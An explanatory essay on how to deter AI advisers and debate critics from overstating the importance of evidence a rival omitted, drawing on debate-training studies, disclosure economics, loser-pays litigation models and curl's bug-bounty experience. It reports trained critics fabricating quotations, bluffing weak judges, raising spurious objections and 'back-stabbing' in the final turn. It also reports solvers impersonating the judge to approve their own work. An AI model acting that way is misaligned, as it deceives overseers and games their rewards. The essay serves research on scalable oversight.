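# Deterring AI advisers from inflating the relevance of evidence a rival omitted

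## Two advisers, an omission and a challenge

Decision-makers often depend on evidence that someone else chose. A court sees the documents that each side's lawyers bring, and a minister reads the studies that interest groups send. AI safety researchers hope to use a similar arrangement to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AI advisers with opposed incentives attack each other's cases, and an overseer (the person or institution that makes the decision) acts on what they present. If an adviser earns a reward for exposing what its rival left out, the arrangement should catch omissions as well as false statements. But almost every case leaves something out, and this reward gives the adviser a reason to call each omission decisive.

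Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the best-known version of this arrangement in *AI safety via debate*. In AI debate, two models argue in short turns before a weaker judge, who picks a winner, and one model's gain is the other's loss. The proposal rests on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treat as an empirical question. Developers now train large models this way. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) gave a critic whatever share of the reward the criticised model failed to win, and had to cap the critic's word count to stop it from exploiting the judge. Few experiments study disputes about omitted evidence directly, so much of what follows draws on related cases such as debate training, litigation and whistleblowing.

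### The flood-defence plan

An official will approve a flood-defence plan if its chance of success is at least 0.60. Adviser A, which gains if the plan goes ahead, submits evidence that puts the chance at 0.70. A leaves out a soil survey, which would lower the estimate to 0.66, and a maintenance record, which would lower it to 0.45.

Adviser B, which gains if the official turns the plan down, finds the survey and makes a challenge, a claim that its rival omitted evidence that matters to the decision. B says the survey lowers the chance of success to 0.40. B is now the challenger and A the accused adviser. A judge (the official, another person or an AI model) upholds the challenge if the omitted evidence was material, meaning it would have changed the official's decision. Otherwise the judge rejects it.

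B is paid to look for what A omitted because A's file can mislead even if everything in it is true and an opponent also presents evidence. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (Cao and Sun, 2026) gives an example in which two opposed advocates draw on the same population of results. One result in five is a 9 and the rest are 4s, so the true average is 5. If one advocate shows only 9s, the other shows only 4s, and they show equal numbers of results, a reader who averages what is shown gets 6.5.

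A warier reader would take silence as a bad sign, but many people aren't suspicious enough of it. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory game in which senders showed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were too trusting when information was missing, unless they got repeated feedback.

There is also a theoretical reason to penalize hiding evidence. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, model advisers who can conceal evidence but can't falsify it, and who sometimes have none, so silence is ambiguous. When neither showing nor hiding evidence has a cost, each adviser discloses exactly what it would have disclosed alone.

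That changes once concealment is penalised. An adviser will then hide evidence only if the decision maker would draw a more favourable conclusion from its silence than from the evidence itself. But the adviser expects the rival's evidence to move the decision maker's belief back, on average, towards what the hidden evidence supports. Hiding therefore achieves less, and each adviser discloses more because the other does. The model takes the penalty as given, and neither adviser can uncover the other's documents. Rewarding B out of A's score could create such a penalty. In the same model, a rule that penalises disclosure has the opposite effect. A second adviser then discourages the first from disclosing, and the decision maker can end up worse off than with one adviser, even if the two have opposite interests.

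An early experiment gives some idea of how much an opponent can correct for a misleading choice of evidence. Irving and colleagues had two programs, one honest and one dishonest, argue over which handwritten digit an image showed. The judge saw only the pixels they revealed. Neither program could lie about a pixel, but the dishonest one could choose pixels to mislead. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time when shown six random pixels. When the programs committed to their answers in advance and took turns choosing the six pixels, the right answer won 88.9% of the time.

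In that game, though, a player reveals a pixel and the judge works out what it means, whereas B reveals a survey and also tells the judge how much the survey matters. The reward goes wrong on that second statement.

### Why the reward invites overclaiming

Suppose B earns 1 for an upheld challenge and loses nothing for a rejected one. If B reports the survey honestly, the judge sees that 0.66 is still above 0.60 and rejects the challenge, so B earns nothing. If B reports 0.40, and a judge with no training in soil mechanics believes it one time in five, B can expect to earn 0.2. B therefore has reason to challenge even the smallest omission, and no reason to describe any omission modestly. Stating that an omission matters more than the challenger has reason to believe is called overclaiming.

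The measure of overclaiming is the gap between what B says and what B has grounds to think, which may differ from the truth. Irving and colleagues suggest that when an argument combines several weak pieces of evidence, debaters could have to state their confidence in each, so that a rival can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it. This helps to measure the gap, because a rival would have nothing to attack if B had said "0.66" but can check the "0.40" that B did say.

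How much AI advisers omit is less clear than the example suggests. Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, gave 12 language-model configurations six facts about a decision, three favourable and three adverse, and asked for a short summary, first neutrally and then on behalf of an institution with a goal such as raising enrolment. The goal hardly changed which facts the models included. The largest shift, in a small Llama model, was roughly one fact in every eleven summaries. But all 12 changed their wording in ways that made benefits sound larger or harms milder. This suggests that these models readily slant their descriptions, which is what overclaiming consists of. It doesn't show that omissions will be rare, because an adviser that searches a whole archive has far more room to omit than one that summarises six facts.

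A model that is trying to mislead people can do a good deal of damage with true statements alone. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies (2026)* describes an AI that argued for conspiracy theories after being told to say only true things. In the cases where it complied, it had 64% of the persuasive effect of the same AI without that restriction, apparently because it stressed suggestive facts and left out context.

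### What makes an omission material

To decide whether B's challenge deserves a reward, the official needs to measure how much a document matters. The standard measure is the value of information, which is how much seeing the evidence is expected to improve the decision. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, work it out for this kind of yes-or-no choice.

Suppose the official gains 0.40 by approving a plan that succeeds, loses 0.60 by approving one that fails, and gets nothing by rejecting the plan. Approving a plan whose chance of success is *p* is then worth *p* − 0.60 on average, which is why the official's threshold is 0.60. Now suppose a document moves the official's estimate from *q* to *p*. If both estimates are on the same side of 0.60, the decision stays the same and the document is worth nothing. If they are on opposite sides, the decision changes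 and the document is worth |*p* − 0.60|, the distance from the new estimate to the threshold.

| Document added to A's file | Chance of success | Decision | Value of the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | Approve | – |
| Soil survey | 0.66 | Approve | 0 |
| Maintenance record | 0.45 | Reject | 0.15 |
| Soil survey as B describes it | 0.40 | Reject | 0.20 |

So the survey is relevant, because it moves the estimate, but it isn't material. It is worth nothing, yet B's description makes it seem worth more than the maintenance record.

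A soil survey for a flood defence can be worth something before anyone opens it, even if its result turns out to be worth zero. Suppose the official thinks the survey has an even chance of raising the estimate to 0.84, one chance in four of lowering it to 0.66, and one chance in four of lowering it to 0.46. (These average out to 0.70, as they must if 0.70 was a sensible estimate.) Only the last result would change the decision, and it would save 0.14, so the unopened survey is worth a quarter of that, 0.035, which is a good reason to open it. Once the result is known to be 0.66, the survey is worth zero because it can no longer change the decision. B had read the survey before it made the challenge, so it can't defend itself by pointing to what the survey might have contained.

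Two features of this definition cause problems later. First, materiality depends on the decision as well as the document. With a threshold of 0.68, the same survey would have led to the plan's rejection. Second, Frankel and Kamenica value each piece of information in isolation. If A had left out three documents that each took 0.04 off the estimate, no single one would be material, but together they would lower it to 0.58 and change the decision. A judge who rules on one omission at a time would miss that, and A could exploit this by omitting many small things instead of one large one.

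### Three faults behind the same ruling

Suppose the judge examines the survey, arrives at 0.66 and rejects the challenge. How did B come to say 0.40?

B may have invented the omission. The survey may not exist, or A may have already submitted it. B may also have exaggerated the relevance of a real omission, calculating 0.66 but reporting 0.40 in order to win. Or B may have made an honest mistake, such as assuming that a layer of soft clay runs under the whole embankment when it lies under one short stretch.

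Deterrence is the right response to invention and exaggeration, because B knew better and would stop if it gained nothing from them. If B sincerely misjudged the evidence, it needs better analysis. Penalizing B for a sincere mistake mostly teaches it to keep quiet whenever it is unsure, so it may later say nothing about the maintenance record.

The judge's ruling is the same in each case. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies (2025)* defines deception by a language model as a deliberate attempt to conceal or fabricate facts to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false. The judge can't observe the model's intention or its belief, only a claim of 0.40 and a survey that supports 0.66. An invented omission is sometimes easier to catch, since the judge can ask for the document, but if nobody can produce the survey, A may have hidden it well. The judge has no such check for exaggeration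 or honest error unless B's working is open to inspection.

### The two errors

Any rule for challenges can fail by rewarding trivial ones or by losing true ones, and most changes that reduce one failure increase the other.

In the case of the trivial challenge, if the judge believes B about the survey, the official turns down a plan with a 0.66 chance of success and forgoes a gain of 0.06. If the official reads the survey and approves the plan anyway, the decision is unharmed, but the time spent reading is lost. If the judge has already rewarded B by then, B has also learned that exaggeration earns reward.

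*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies a debate in which each side can reveal only a fixed number of true facts before the judge's patience runs out. If the answer depends on no more facts than one side can reveal, an honest debater can show them all. If it depends on more, the judge can be badly wrong even when every statement is true and the judge reasons perfectly from what it saw. A trivial challenge takes the place of one of the facts a side could have revealed.

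A may respond to many petty challenges by putting everything it has into the file, which can also do harm. *Should I Stay or Should I Show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) reports that people sorting emails into genuine and fraudulent were right about 79% of the time unaided and about 76% when they always saw a machine's prediction. On a task with noisy images, the extra information raised accuracy from about 77% to 85%. A prediction differs from a soil survey, but the email result shows that real readers, unlike the ideal one in the formula, can do worse with more information.

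If B finds the maintenance record and says nothing, the official approves a plan with a 0.45 chance of success, at an expected loss of 0.15. When advisers withhold true challenges to avoid a penalty, this is called silencing. It is hard to notice because a challenge that nobody makes leaves no record. It also weakens the reward's effect on A, which can omit evidence more safely once it can predict that the penalty will deter B from speaking.

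On these figures, losing the maintenance record does two and a half times as much harm as being misled by the survey. A penalty that stops three successful exaggerations like B's for each true challenge it silences therefore makes the official slightly better off, while one that stops only two makes the official worse off. The ratio is specific to this example and could easily reverse with a different threshold or an official who has very little time, so how often each error happens in practice matters a great deal.

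There are four main positions on what the overseer should do. The first is to make B deposit something of value as a stake, which it loses if the judge rejects its challenge for any reason. The second is to punish only baseless challenges, those B had no reasonable grounds to make, and not honest mistakes. The third is to let A rebut the challenge before the judge rules, since A has a strong incentive to point out that the survey only lowers the estimate to 0.66. The fourth is to send some challenges to an audit, a more expensive and more accurate check of how much the omitted evidence matters, and pay B according to the effect the audit measures.

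## What AI critics do when they are rewarded only for persuading

B's reward depends on what the judge believes, and in the flood-defence example that alone gave B a reason to say 0.40 instead of 0.66. Experiments can test whether a real model learns to do this. The debate-training study that Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in August 2026 examines this closely, because their critic was rewarded only for persuading a judge, and they read what it wrote as training went on.

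### Training a critic against a weaker judge

One model, comparable to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, acted as both solver and critic. The solver answered a competition-style mathematics problem and showed its working, and the critic read the solution and replied. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then judged whether the solver's final answer was right. The researchers had the answer key but used it only to measure accuracy, not to set rewards in the debates. They also kept the judge frozen, meaning it learned nothing from the debates, so a trick that worked on it once would keep working.

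The judge voted eight times on each debate, and the solver and critic split the reward in proportion to their votes. If six votes went to the solver, it earned 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25. A critic that admits a correct solution is correct loses nearly every vote and earns close to nothing. If it objects anyway and sways one vote, it earns 0.125. If the objection fails, it earns no less than if it had agreed, so it may as well always object. The same reasoning applied to B and the soil survey.

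Although the critic was rewarded only for persuading, one of its prompts, which the researchers called "Honest Broker", put truth ahead of winning. It told the critic to raise only a single error that changed the final answer, to ignore minor issues, and to confirm any correct solution. The equivalent for B would be an instruction to challenge only material omissions. A second prompt asked for the strongest evidence against the solution and told the critic not to suggest that the solution was right. By the end of training, the choice of prompt made no difference.

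The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did late in training, by which time it had settled on two kinds of objection. In some, it pointed out steps that the solver really had skipped or hadn't justified, and the judge found these convincing. In others, it disputed the wording of the problem, such as whether it meant real or complex numbers. These seldom won a majority of the votes but occasionally won a few, which still earned the critic some reward.

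The objections about skipped steps come closest to B's position. The judge had instructions to rule only on the final answer. If a solver skips a step and still gets the right answer, the critic's complaint is true but should make no difference to the ruling, like the soil survey. Kenton and colleagues don't say how many of the successful complaints were of this sort.

One transcript shows how a critic responded to the instruction to raise only errors that matter. The problem asked when three logarithmic expressions form a geometric sequence. The solver found both answers and checked a special case separately. The critic replied that the solution contained a "single, outcome-changing error", a phrase from its prompt, and described a contradiction that wasn't there. The critic still used the language of materiality, but applied it to whatever objection it had available. In this case the judge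 worked through the algebra and rejected the objection.

That judge could do the algebra. The researchers also tested one that couldn't, by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its visible answers to under fifty words. The critic had exaggerated to the abler judge, but with this one it relied mostly on what the researchers call "audacious bluffs". It made up quotations from the solver's work or claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and it put its accusations in bold type and capitals. The judge was easy to sway, even though it had the text that would have exposed a false quotation. The researchers drew these descriptions from a partly automated reading of transcripts and give no rate for the fabrications, so it isn't clear how common they were.

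Another of their tests suggests that the problem is the critic's reward rather than training itself. They told the solver to give wrong answers on purpose. Training gradually undid the effect of that instruction too, and the solver went back to solving the problems correctly because that was the easier way to win. The critic was trained with the same kind of reward, but when they told it to mislead the weakened judge, it kept inventing errors throughout training.

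Training with a critic still helped. When the solver trained alone, it learned to write passages posing as the judge or critic and approving its own work, and its accuracy fell while its reward rose. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% for a model rewarded directly from the answer key. Accuracy also stayed near its peak for much longer with the critic. An overseer who responds to overclaiming by refusing to hear critics could easily end up worse off.

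### Word limits and what the critic could have known

These results depended on the cap on the critic's word count. In early runs without it, the critic's replies grew longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long answers. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with a deduction for going over, made the contest more even. At 150 words the critic was more aggressive and occasionally gained an advantage, but the solver's accuracy did not fall. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training leads players to fool the judge unless something restrains them. They also acknowledge that, under a word limit, a critic with a real but subtle point may not have room to explain it.

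A word limit would probably help less in disputes about omissions. B can exaggerate in seven words ("The survey lowers the chance to 0.40"), but showing that the maintenance record really lowers it to 0.45 could take several pages. A tight limit would therefore leave room for the exaggeration and cut into B's proof about the maintenance record.

If the critic couldn't tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, its attacks on correct solutions were mistakes rather than overclaiming. The researchers also trained the critic separately, against a fixed solver, and this time used the answer key. In one version they rewarded the critic when its own verdict on a solution was right, and it learned to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones reasonably well. This doesn't settle what the debate-trained critic believed about any particular solution, because its training was different, but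 it makes simple inability a poor explanation for its behaviour.

In the other version, the critic was rewarded for persuading the judge to reach the correct verdict. It improved only slowly. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were either too erratic to learn from or too hard to change. A critic that is right about the case and rewarded for correct verdicts may therefore still struggle to get the right ruling, and a rule that punishes every rejected challenge would also punish that critic.

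Rewarding accuracy would solve this problem if there were an answer key. But the official deciding on the flood defences doesn't have one, and neither would the supervisors of an AI system that knows more than they do.

### The back-stab, and two proposed repairs

Kenton and colleagues also discuss a similar experiment that another team ran at about the same time, in which the judge did worse. Two copies of Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, debated solutions to competition mathematics problems, with Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, as the judge. In the longer version of the debate, the critic spoke, the solver replied and the critic spoke again.

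The solver's answers kept improving, as in the DeepMind study. But after about fifty training steps the judge's rulings got much worse, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. With a judge as strong as the debaters, the decline was slower and less severe. The team reports only one training run for each setting, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

The critics in the transcripts used two strategies. In the "spurious-critique" strategy, the critic condemned every solution, whatever its quality, in strong, emotive language, calling it incomplete or short of a proper proof. In the "back-stab", which appeared only in the longer debates, the critic agreed that the solution looked correct, then called it wrong in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. B could do much the same by calling A's file complete, then bringing up the soil survey in its last sentence.

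The team attributes this to two features of the game. The critic was rewarded only for rejection, not for honesty, and it had the last word. To address the first, they suggest a large penalty whenever the solver can show that an objection was spurious. To address the second, they suggest that both sides make their final statements at the same time. They don't promise that these changes would work, because fixing one fault might only lead to a subtler one.

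Kenton and colleagues explain the contrast with their own results differently. The other team's model could already solve nearly all of its problems, so the team cut its reasoning short to make the task harder, which left the model less to learn from the debate. That may be part of the reason, but the DeepMind critic also beat the solver almost every time on hard problems before it had a word limit. The shared fault seems to be an unrestrained critic, and the difference in problem sets probably affects how quickly the damage shows.

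*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) comes close to testing both repairs. Its critic could agree or disagree with a solution, and could win by agreeing with a correct one. The critic couldn't change sides partway through, which rules out the back-stab, and in each round the two sides wrote their speeches without seeing each other's. The experiments used programming problems and visual logic puzzles, with five pairs of models, each made up of a stronger debater and a weaker judge.

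In three pairs, judges who heard the critic accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers than when they heard only the solver, and they rejected correct answers about as often as before. These pairs did not have the wave of false objections that the other team saw. In the remaining two pairs, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge treated its objections as testimony, checking the work much less often after hearing them.

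This is encouraging, but it doesn't test the incentives. Elasky and colleagues did not train their models on the outcome, so "winning" was only an instruction, and the DeepMind critic was fairly honest at the start, when it often conceded. The two repairs need a trial in which the critic has thousands of chances to learn that lying is rewarded. Kenton and colleagues made some preliminary runs that allowed a draw, which might have rewarded a critic for not objecting. These runs did no better than training without a critic, though the researchers give few details. They also found that a rebuttal from the solver partly made up for a weaker judge.

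### Errors are not omissions

These critics all attacked errors in a solution the judge could read. None accused the solver of withholding evidence, so the results apply to omission challenges only by analogy.

Some experiments recounted by Elasky and colleagues come closer. Debaters argued over questions about a long passage that they could read but the judge could not. Debate can then work better than hearing from one adviser, because the debaters bring out the parts of the passage that matter. The advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too. This supports the idea of rewarding a rival for filling gaps in the file. But those debaters competed over the answer to a question and earned no separate reward for showing that a rival's omission was important, which is the reward that tempts B.

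Critics may be more tempted to exaggerate about omissions, because those claims are harder to check. A judge can check a claim that the third line of a proof is wrong by reading that line. To check B's claim that the survey lowers the chance of success to 0.40, the official has to read the survey, understand how clay behaves under an embankment and combine that with everything else in A's file. The official is then in something like the position of the judge whose reasoning the researchers had switched off. But the official can ask B to produce the document, so exaggeration seems more likely to be a problem than invention, though no result here measures either for omissions.

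### Overclaiming without debate training

Critics can overclaim without any training against an opponent. In *PRISM*, Phan Phuoc Loc, Huynh La Viet and colleagues (2026) compared human reviewers with five AI systems that write detailed criticisms of research papers, using 600 submissions to machine learning conferences. An AI judge checked each criticism against the paper and found that two of the systems, Reviewer2 and CycleReviewer, had invented about 3.6% and about 16.2% of the flaws they reported. None of the systems or human reviewers invented a flaw that was more than minor.

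If that is right, these reviewers behave much better than the debate-trained critic in front of a weakened judge. Reviewer2 also found 64% of the critical flaws on the benchmark's combined list, compared with 31% for the human reviewers, so its low rate of invention didn't come from making few criticisms. This suggests that current models don't fabricate serious accusations much until they are rewarded for it, though the tasks and models differ too much to be sure.

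The zero is somewhat doubtful, however, because a single small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was also the DeepMind judge, decided which flaws were real and how serious they were. When 15 senior researchers repeated some of its work on 25 papers, they agreed with it 78% of the time about whether a flaw was real. Their agreement on severity, which an overclaiming critic would exaggerate, was only fair after correcting for chance.

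The human reviewers found significantly more critical flaws in papers that the conferences went on to reject, but the AI systems' flaw scores hardly differed between accepted and rejected papers. Counting fabrications doesn't reveal this weakness, because a reviewer can write only true sentences and still tell the editor little about which papers to reject. The same would be true of an adviser that challenged every file equally strongly.

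Software security gives a longer record, in which the critics did have money at stake. Daniel Stenberg, the founder of curl, a program for transferring data over the internet, estimates in *The pressure* that it has some thirty billion installations. In April 2019 the project started a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws, and it paid more than $100,000 in total for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. Until 2025, more than 15% of reports described real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, as people submitted large numbers of reports written with AI. Stenberg complained of machine-made nonsense, but also of human reporters who tried to "twist whatever they find into something horribly bad". The project stopped paying at the end of January 2026 to remove the incentive to make things up.

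The project had tried milder measures first. LWN, a news site for Linux developers, reports from a talk by Stenberg that the project asked people to declare whether they had used AI. Three or four said they had, and then people stopped admitting it. Banning offenders failed because they could open a new account the next day, and public ridicule helped somewhat. An overseer who controls both advisers wouldn't face the problem of new accounts, but the failure of disclosure suggests that other rules that depend on the critic's own honesty may fail too.

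The one-sided reward explains part of this, but the evidence is mixed. Reports dropped sharply after the bounty ended, but the project had also moved to a different reporting platform at the same time, and Stenberg wondered whether that was part of the reason. Other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Rails, had seen no comparable flood, so money can't have been the whole cause.

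Reports then picked up again, even though curl no longer paid for them. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) describes a volume in April about double that of 2025, with nearly every reporter using AI and the share of confirmed vulnerabilities back at 15% or 16%. When a reader asked what the project had done to cause this, Stenberg, who posts as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Better models had eliminated most of the bogus reports, so that improvement can't be credited to ending the bounty. Ending it also didn't stop people from reporting real vulnerabilities. curl paid for reports only in January 2026, yet by November it had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, almost as many as in the whole life of the bounty.

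What the better tools have not cured is overclaiming. In early November Anthropic's automated scanner sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the project's rulings:

| Ruling by curl's maintainers | Reports |
|---|---|
| A real vulnerability | 5 |
| A real bug, but not a security problem | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Four in five of these reports described something real but gave it the wrong importance, compared with about 43% of the year's other reports. This is the closest real case to B's soil survey, a true finding that doesn't change the decision. The comparison is a little unfair to the scanner because it had rated 44 of the 45 as low in severity, and curl had recently raised its bar for what counts as a vulnerability. Even so, Stenberg judged the reports to be high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities".

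curl wasn't paying for these reports, so a bounty can't explain the eagerness. It may simply be poor judgement about what matters in practice, since the scanner tends to find problems that no user has ever run into. If so, a penalty would do little to cure it. The errors do run heavily in one direction, though. curl now assesses its less serious reports in public, where anyone can dispute a rating, as Stenberg explains in *Scrutinize our assessments*. Some people worried that reporters would post a grave flaw there by mistake, thinking it minor. Stenberg thought the risk low because it is "basically unheard of" for a reporter to understate a problem.

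In *Refute-or-Promote*, Agarwal (2026) found the same tendency in groups of AI agents that looked for defects in widely used software. Other agents challenged each finding before anyone reported it, and they rejected about 79% of roughly 171 candidates. They also lowered the claimed severity in eight of the nine cases where Agarwal measured it. Argument alone didn't catch every false finding. Ten reviewing agents unanimously endorsed a serious but nonexistent flaw in OpenSSL, an encryption library, and the claim was rejected only after another agent compiled the software and ran a test.

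An overseer should not simply discourage such critics, because they can also find serious flaws. In September, before it sent curl the 45 mostly trivial reports, Anthropic's scanner found one of the worst vulnerabilities in curl for a long time, a memory error that could in principle let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. Stenberg recommends that report as a model. A penalty harsh enough to prevent the 40 overstated or mistaken reports might also have prevented the report of this vulnerability.

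curl did consider making reporters pay. When the bounty closed, people kept suggesting a small fee for each submission, and Stenberg turned the idea down, though he allowed that the project might need it one day. Collecting and refunding money across borders would be a burden, and a fee would put off some people with legitimate findings. That fee would have fallen on true and false reports alike. A deposit that the reporter gets back when the report proves sound is aimed more narrowly.

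## The case for charging every rejected challenge

The simplest deterrent is to penalize B whenever the judge rejects its challenge, without trying to determine why the challenge failed or what B believed about it. B usually knows better than the judge how strong its challenge is, so a large enough penalty gives B a reason to make only the challenges it expects to win.

Charging advisers for every rejected challenge saves the official's time by deterring weak challenges. It also makes the remaining challenges more informative, because an adviser that risks a penalty must at least think it has a fair chance of succeeding. Without a penalty, an adviser would challenge every file, and the official would learn nothing from the fact that it did.

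### How confident a challenger has to be

*Optimal Awards and Penalties When the Probability of Prevailing Varies Among Plaintiffs* (Polinsky and Rubinfeld, 1993) works out this argument for lawsuits. In its model, a person who has been harmed decides whether to sue whoever caused the harm. Some claimants are more likely to win than others, for example because they kept the receipt for a faulty product. Each claimant knows their own chance of winning, but the injurer knows only how those chances vary across claimants. In the case of the two advisers, B is the claimant, A is the injurer and the omission is the harm.

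Call the chance of winning *p*, the reward for winning *x*, the penalty for losing *y*, and the cost of bringing the case *c*, which the claimant bears either way. On average the claimant can expect to gain

*px* − (1 − *p*)*y* − *c*

Suing pays if this is above zero. Moving everything that contains *p* to one side gives *p*(*x* + *y*) > *y* + *c*, so the claimant should sue only if

*p* > (*y* + *c*) / (*x* + *y*)

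With no penalty, the threshold is *c*/*x*, which is low whenever the reward is large compared with the cost of asking for it, so challenges that are unlikely to succeed are worth making. A penalty raises the threshold, provided the reward is larger than the cost.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies the same logic to AI systems that guess when they don't know. It proposes that the instructions for language model tests state a confidence target and a penalty for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses *y*, and there is no charge for answering, the threshold becomes *y*/(1 + *y*). A penalty of 1 makes an answer worthwhile only above 50% confidence, and a penalty of 9 only above 90%. Below the threshold, a model that follows the incentive says "I don't know", much as B would say nothing about the survey.

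### Raising the reward along with the penalty

A penalty by itself also hurts people with good cases, because they sometimes lose. If it discourages enough of them from suing, injurers have less reason to be careful. Polinsky and Rubinfeld's main result is that raising the award as well can prevent this. Starting from a system with no penalty for losing, some combination of a higher award and a penalty always reduces the number of lawsuits while keeping the injurer's expected bill the same.

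The proof first raises the award and the penalty together, in whatever proportion keeps the threshold where it was. The same people sue, but everyone above the threshold now expects to gain more, because they win often enough for the larger award to outweigh the larger penalty. The injurer's expected bill therefore rises. The proof then raises the penalty further until the bill falls back to its original level. This raises the threshold, so the claimants with the weakest cases drop out.

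In their worked example, two people are equally likely to suffer an injury. One would win in court with a chance of 0.3 and the other with a chance of 0.8, and a lawsuit costs each side $20,000. Suppose the award is $100,000 and the loser pays no penalty beyond its own legal costs. Both claimants sue, because the weak one expects an award of $30,000 and the strong one $80,000, and both amounts exceed the cost of suing. Including its own legal costs, the injurer expects to pay $50,000 in the weak case and $100,000 in the strong one, an average of $75,000.

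If the award rises to $174,000 and losers pay a $46,000 penalty, the weak claimant expects 0.3 × $174,000 − 0.7 × $46,000 = $20,000. That equals the cost of suing, so one more dollar of penalty would deter this claimant. The strong claimant expects $130,000 and has more reason to sue than before. The injurer pays that amount plus its own $20,000 in legal costs, but only for half of the injuries, so its average cost per injury is still $75,000, while total legal costs fall by half.

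Many courts already charge losers something. Under the American rule, each side pays its own costs, whoever wins. Under the British rule, the loser also pays the winner's costs. In this example, switching to the British rule in effect raises the award to $120,000, because the winner recovers $20,000 in costs. It also creates a $20,000 penalty for losing. The weak claimant then expects $22,000 from the court, which is $2,000 more than the cost of suing, and still sues.

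| Rule | Award | Penalty | Chance needed to sue | Weak claimant's net gain | Strong claimant's net gain | Legal costs per injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | $100,000 | $0 | 0.20 | $10,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| British | $120,000 | $20,000 | 0.29 | $2,000 | $72,000 | $40,000 |
| Polinsky and Rubinfeld's | $174,000 | $46,000 | 0.30 | $0 | $110,000 | $20,000 |

The British rule narrowly fails in this example. With an award of $120,000, a penalty of about $23,000 would deter the weak claimant. But the injurer would then expect to pay about $56,000 per injury instead of $75,000, and would have less reason to be careful. The underlying problem is that a side's legal costs have no particular connection to the penalty that would work. Here the right penalty is more than twice the injurer's costs, and the right increase in the award is nearly four times the claimant's costs.

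The mismatch between penalty and reward would probably be worse for AI advisers, whatever loser-pays rules do in real courts. A model may need only a few seconds of computing to answer a challenge. If B had to reimburse A only for that, the penalty would be close to zero, while the reward for a successful exaggeration would stay the same. A could also raise the penalty by writing a needlessly long reply.

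Polinsky and Rubinfeld show that their result still holds when the two sides can settle out of court, though the penalty then works differently. In their model, filing is free and the injurer makes a single offer. Everyone files, however weak the claim, because any offer is better than nothing, and the penalty only discourages people from going to trial. If B could withdraw challenges for free, it could use weak ones in the same way, threatening A over the survey and backing down in return for a concession. An overseer could keep part of B's stake when B withdraws, but that would also discourage B from admitting a mistake.

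### Adviser B's two challenges

B has two possible challenges, an exaggerated one about the soil survey and a true one about the maintenance record. Suppose again that an upheld challenge earns 1 and that the judge upholds the exaggerated challenge one time in five. Suppose also that the judge upholds the true challenge four times in five, and that the effort of making either one subtracts 0.05 from B's reward.

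| Reward | Penalty | Chance B needs | Expected gain from the survey | Expected gain from the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.24 | −0.05 | 0.70 |
| 1.1 | 0.25 | 0.22 | −0.03 | 0.78 |

When a rejected challenge carries no penalty, B needs only a one-in-twenty chance of winning to make a challenge worthwhile, so both the survey and the maintenance record are worth raising. A penalty of 0.25 makes the survey not worth raising, but it also slightly lowers B's expected gain from raising the maintenance record. Increasing the reward to 1.1 more than makes up for that loss, and the survey still isn't worth raising. B then has a stronger reason to search A's archive for documents like the maintenance record, and A has more to fear from hiding them.

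The official doesn't have to set the penalty precisely. With a reward of 1, any penalty between about 0.19 and 3.75 would deter the challenge over the survey but not the one over the record, though the range narrows if the judge is less reliable.

However, the threshold sorts challenges by their chance of winning, not their honesty. Suppose B could raise its chance with the maintenance record from 0.80 to 0.85 by saying that the record lowers the estimate to 0.30 instead of 0.45. If losing carries no penalty, the exaggeration is worth 0.05 to B. With a reward of 1.1 and a penalty of 0.25, it is worth 0.0675, because a more persuasive challenge is both likelier to win the reward and likelier to avoid the penalty. In general, a given increase in the chance of winning is worth that increase multiplied by *x* + *y* instead of by *x*.

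The charge stops B from challenging over trivia, but gives it slightly more reason to overclaim in the challenges it does make. A yes-or-no ruling can't correct this, because the judge is right to uphold a challenge over a material record even if B exaggerates the record's importance. Correcting it would require a penalty based on how far B's figure was from the truth.

The charge also works badly when A leaves out several small things that are material only together. If the judge rules on them one at a time, B incurs a penalty for each, even though B is right that together they are material. B would need to be able to challenge them all at once.

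### Fines, fees and stakes

The formula treats *y* as a number, but the overseer has to decide how to collect it. Platforms that run security-audit contests have tried several methods. In these contests, outside researchers search a company's code for flaws, and a judge decides whether each reported flaw is real and how serious it is. A researcher who disagrees can request a review, called an escalation. Escalations dispute a judge's ruling rather than a rival's omission, but they create the same temptation to appeal every loss.

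Cantina, one of these platforms, fines researchers $100 for each invalid escalation and deducts the money from their future contest earnings. The rule may be less strict in practice, because *How does competition escalation work?*, Rao's article on Cantina's support site, says only that such escalations "can be penalized". The fine's weakness is that a researcher who never wins another prize never pays it. An AI adviser that its developer was about to retire would escape a similar penalty.

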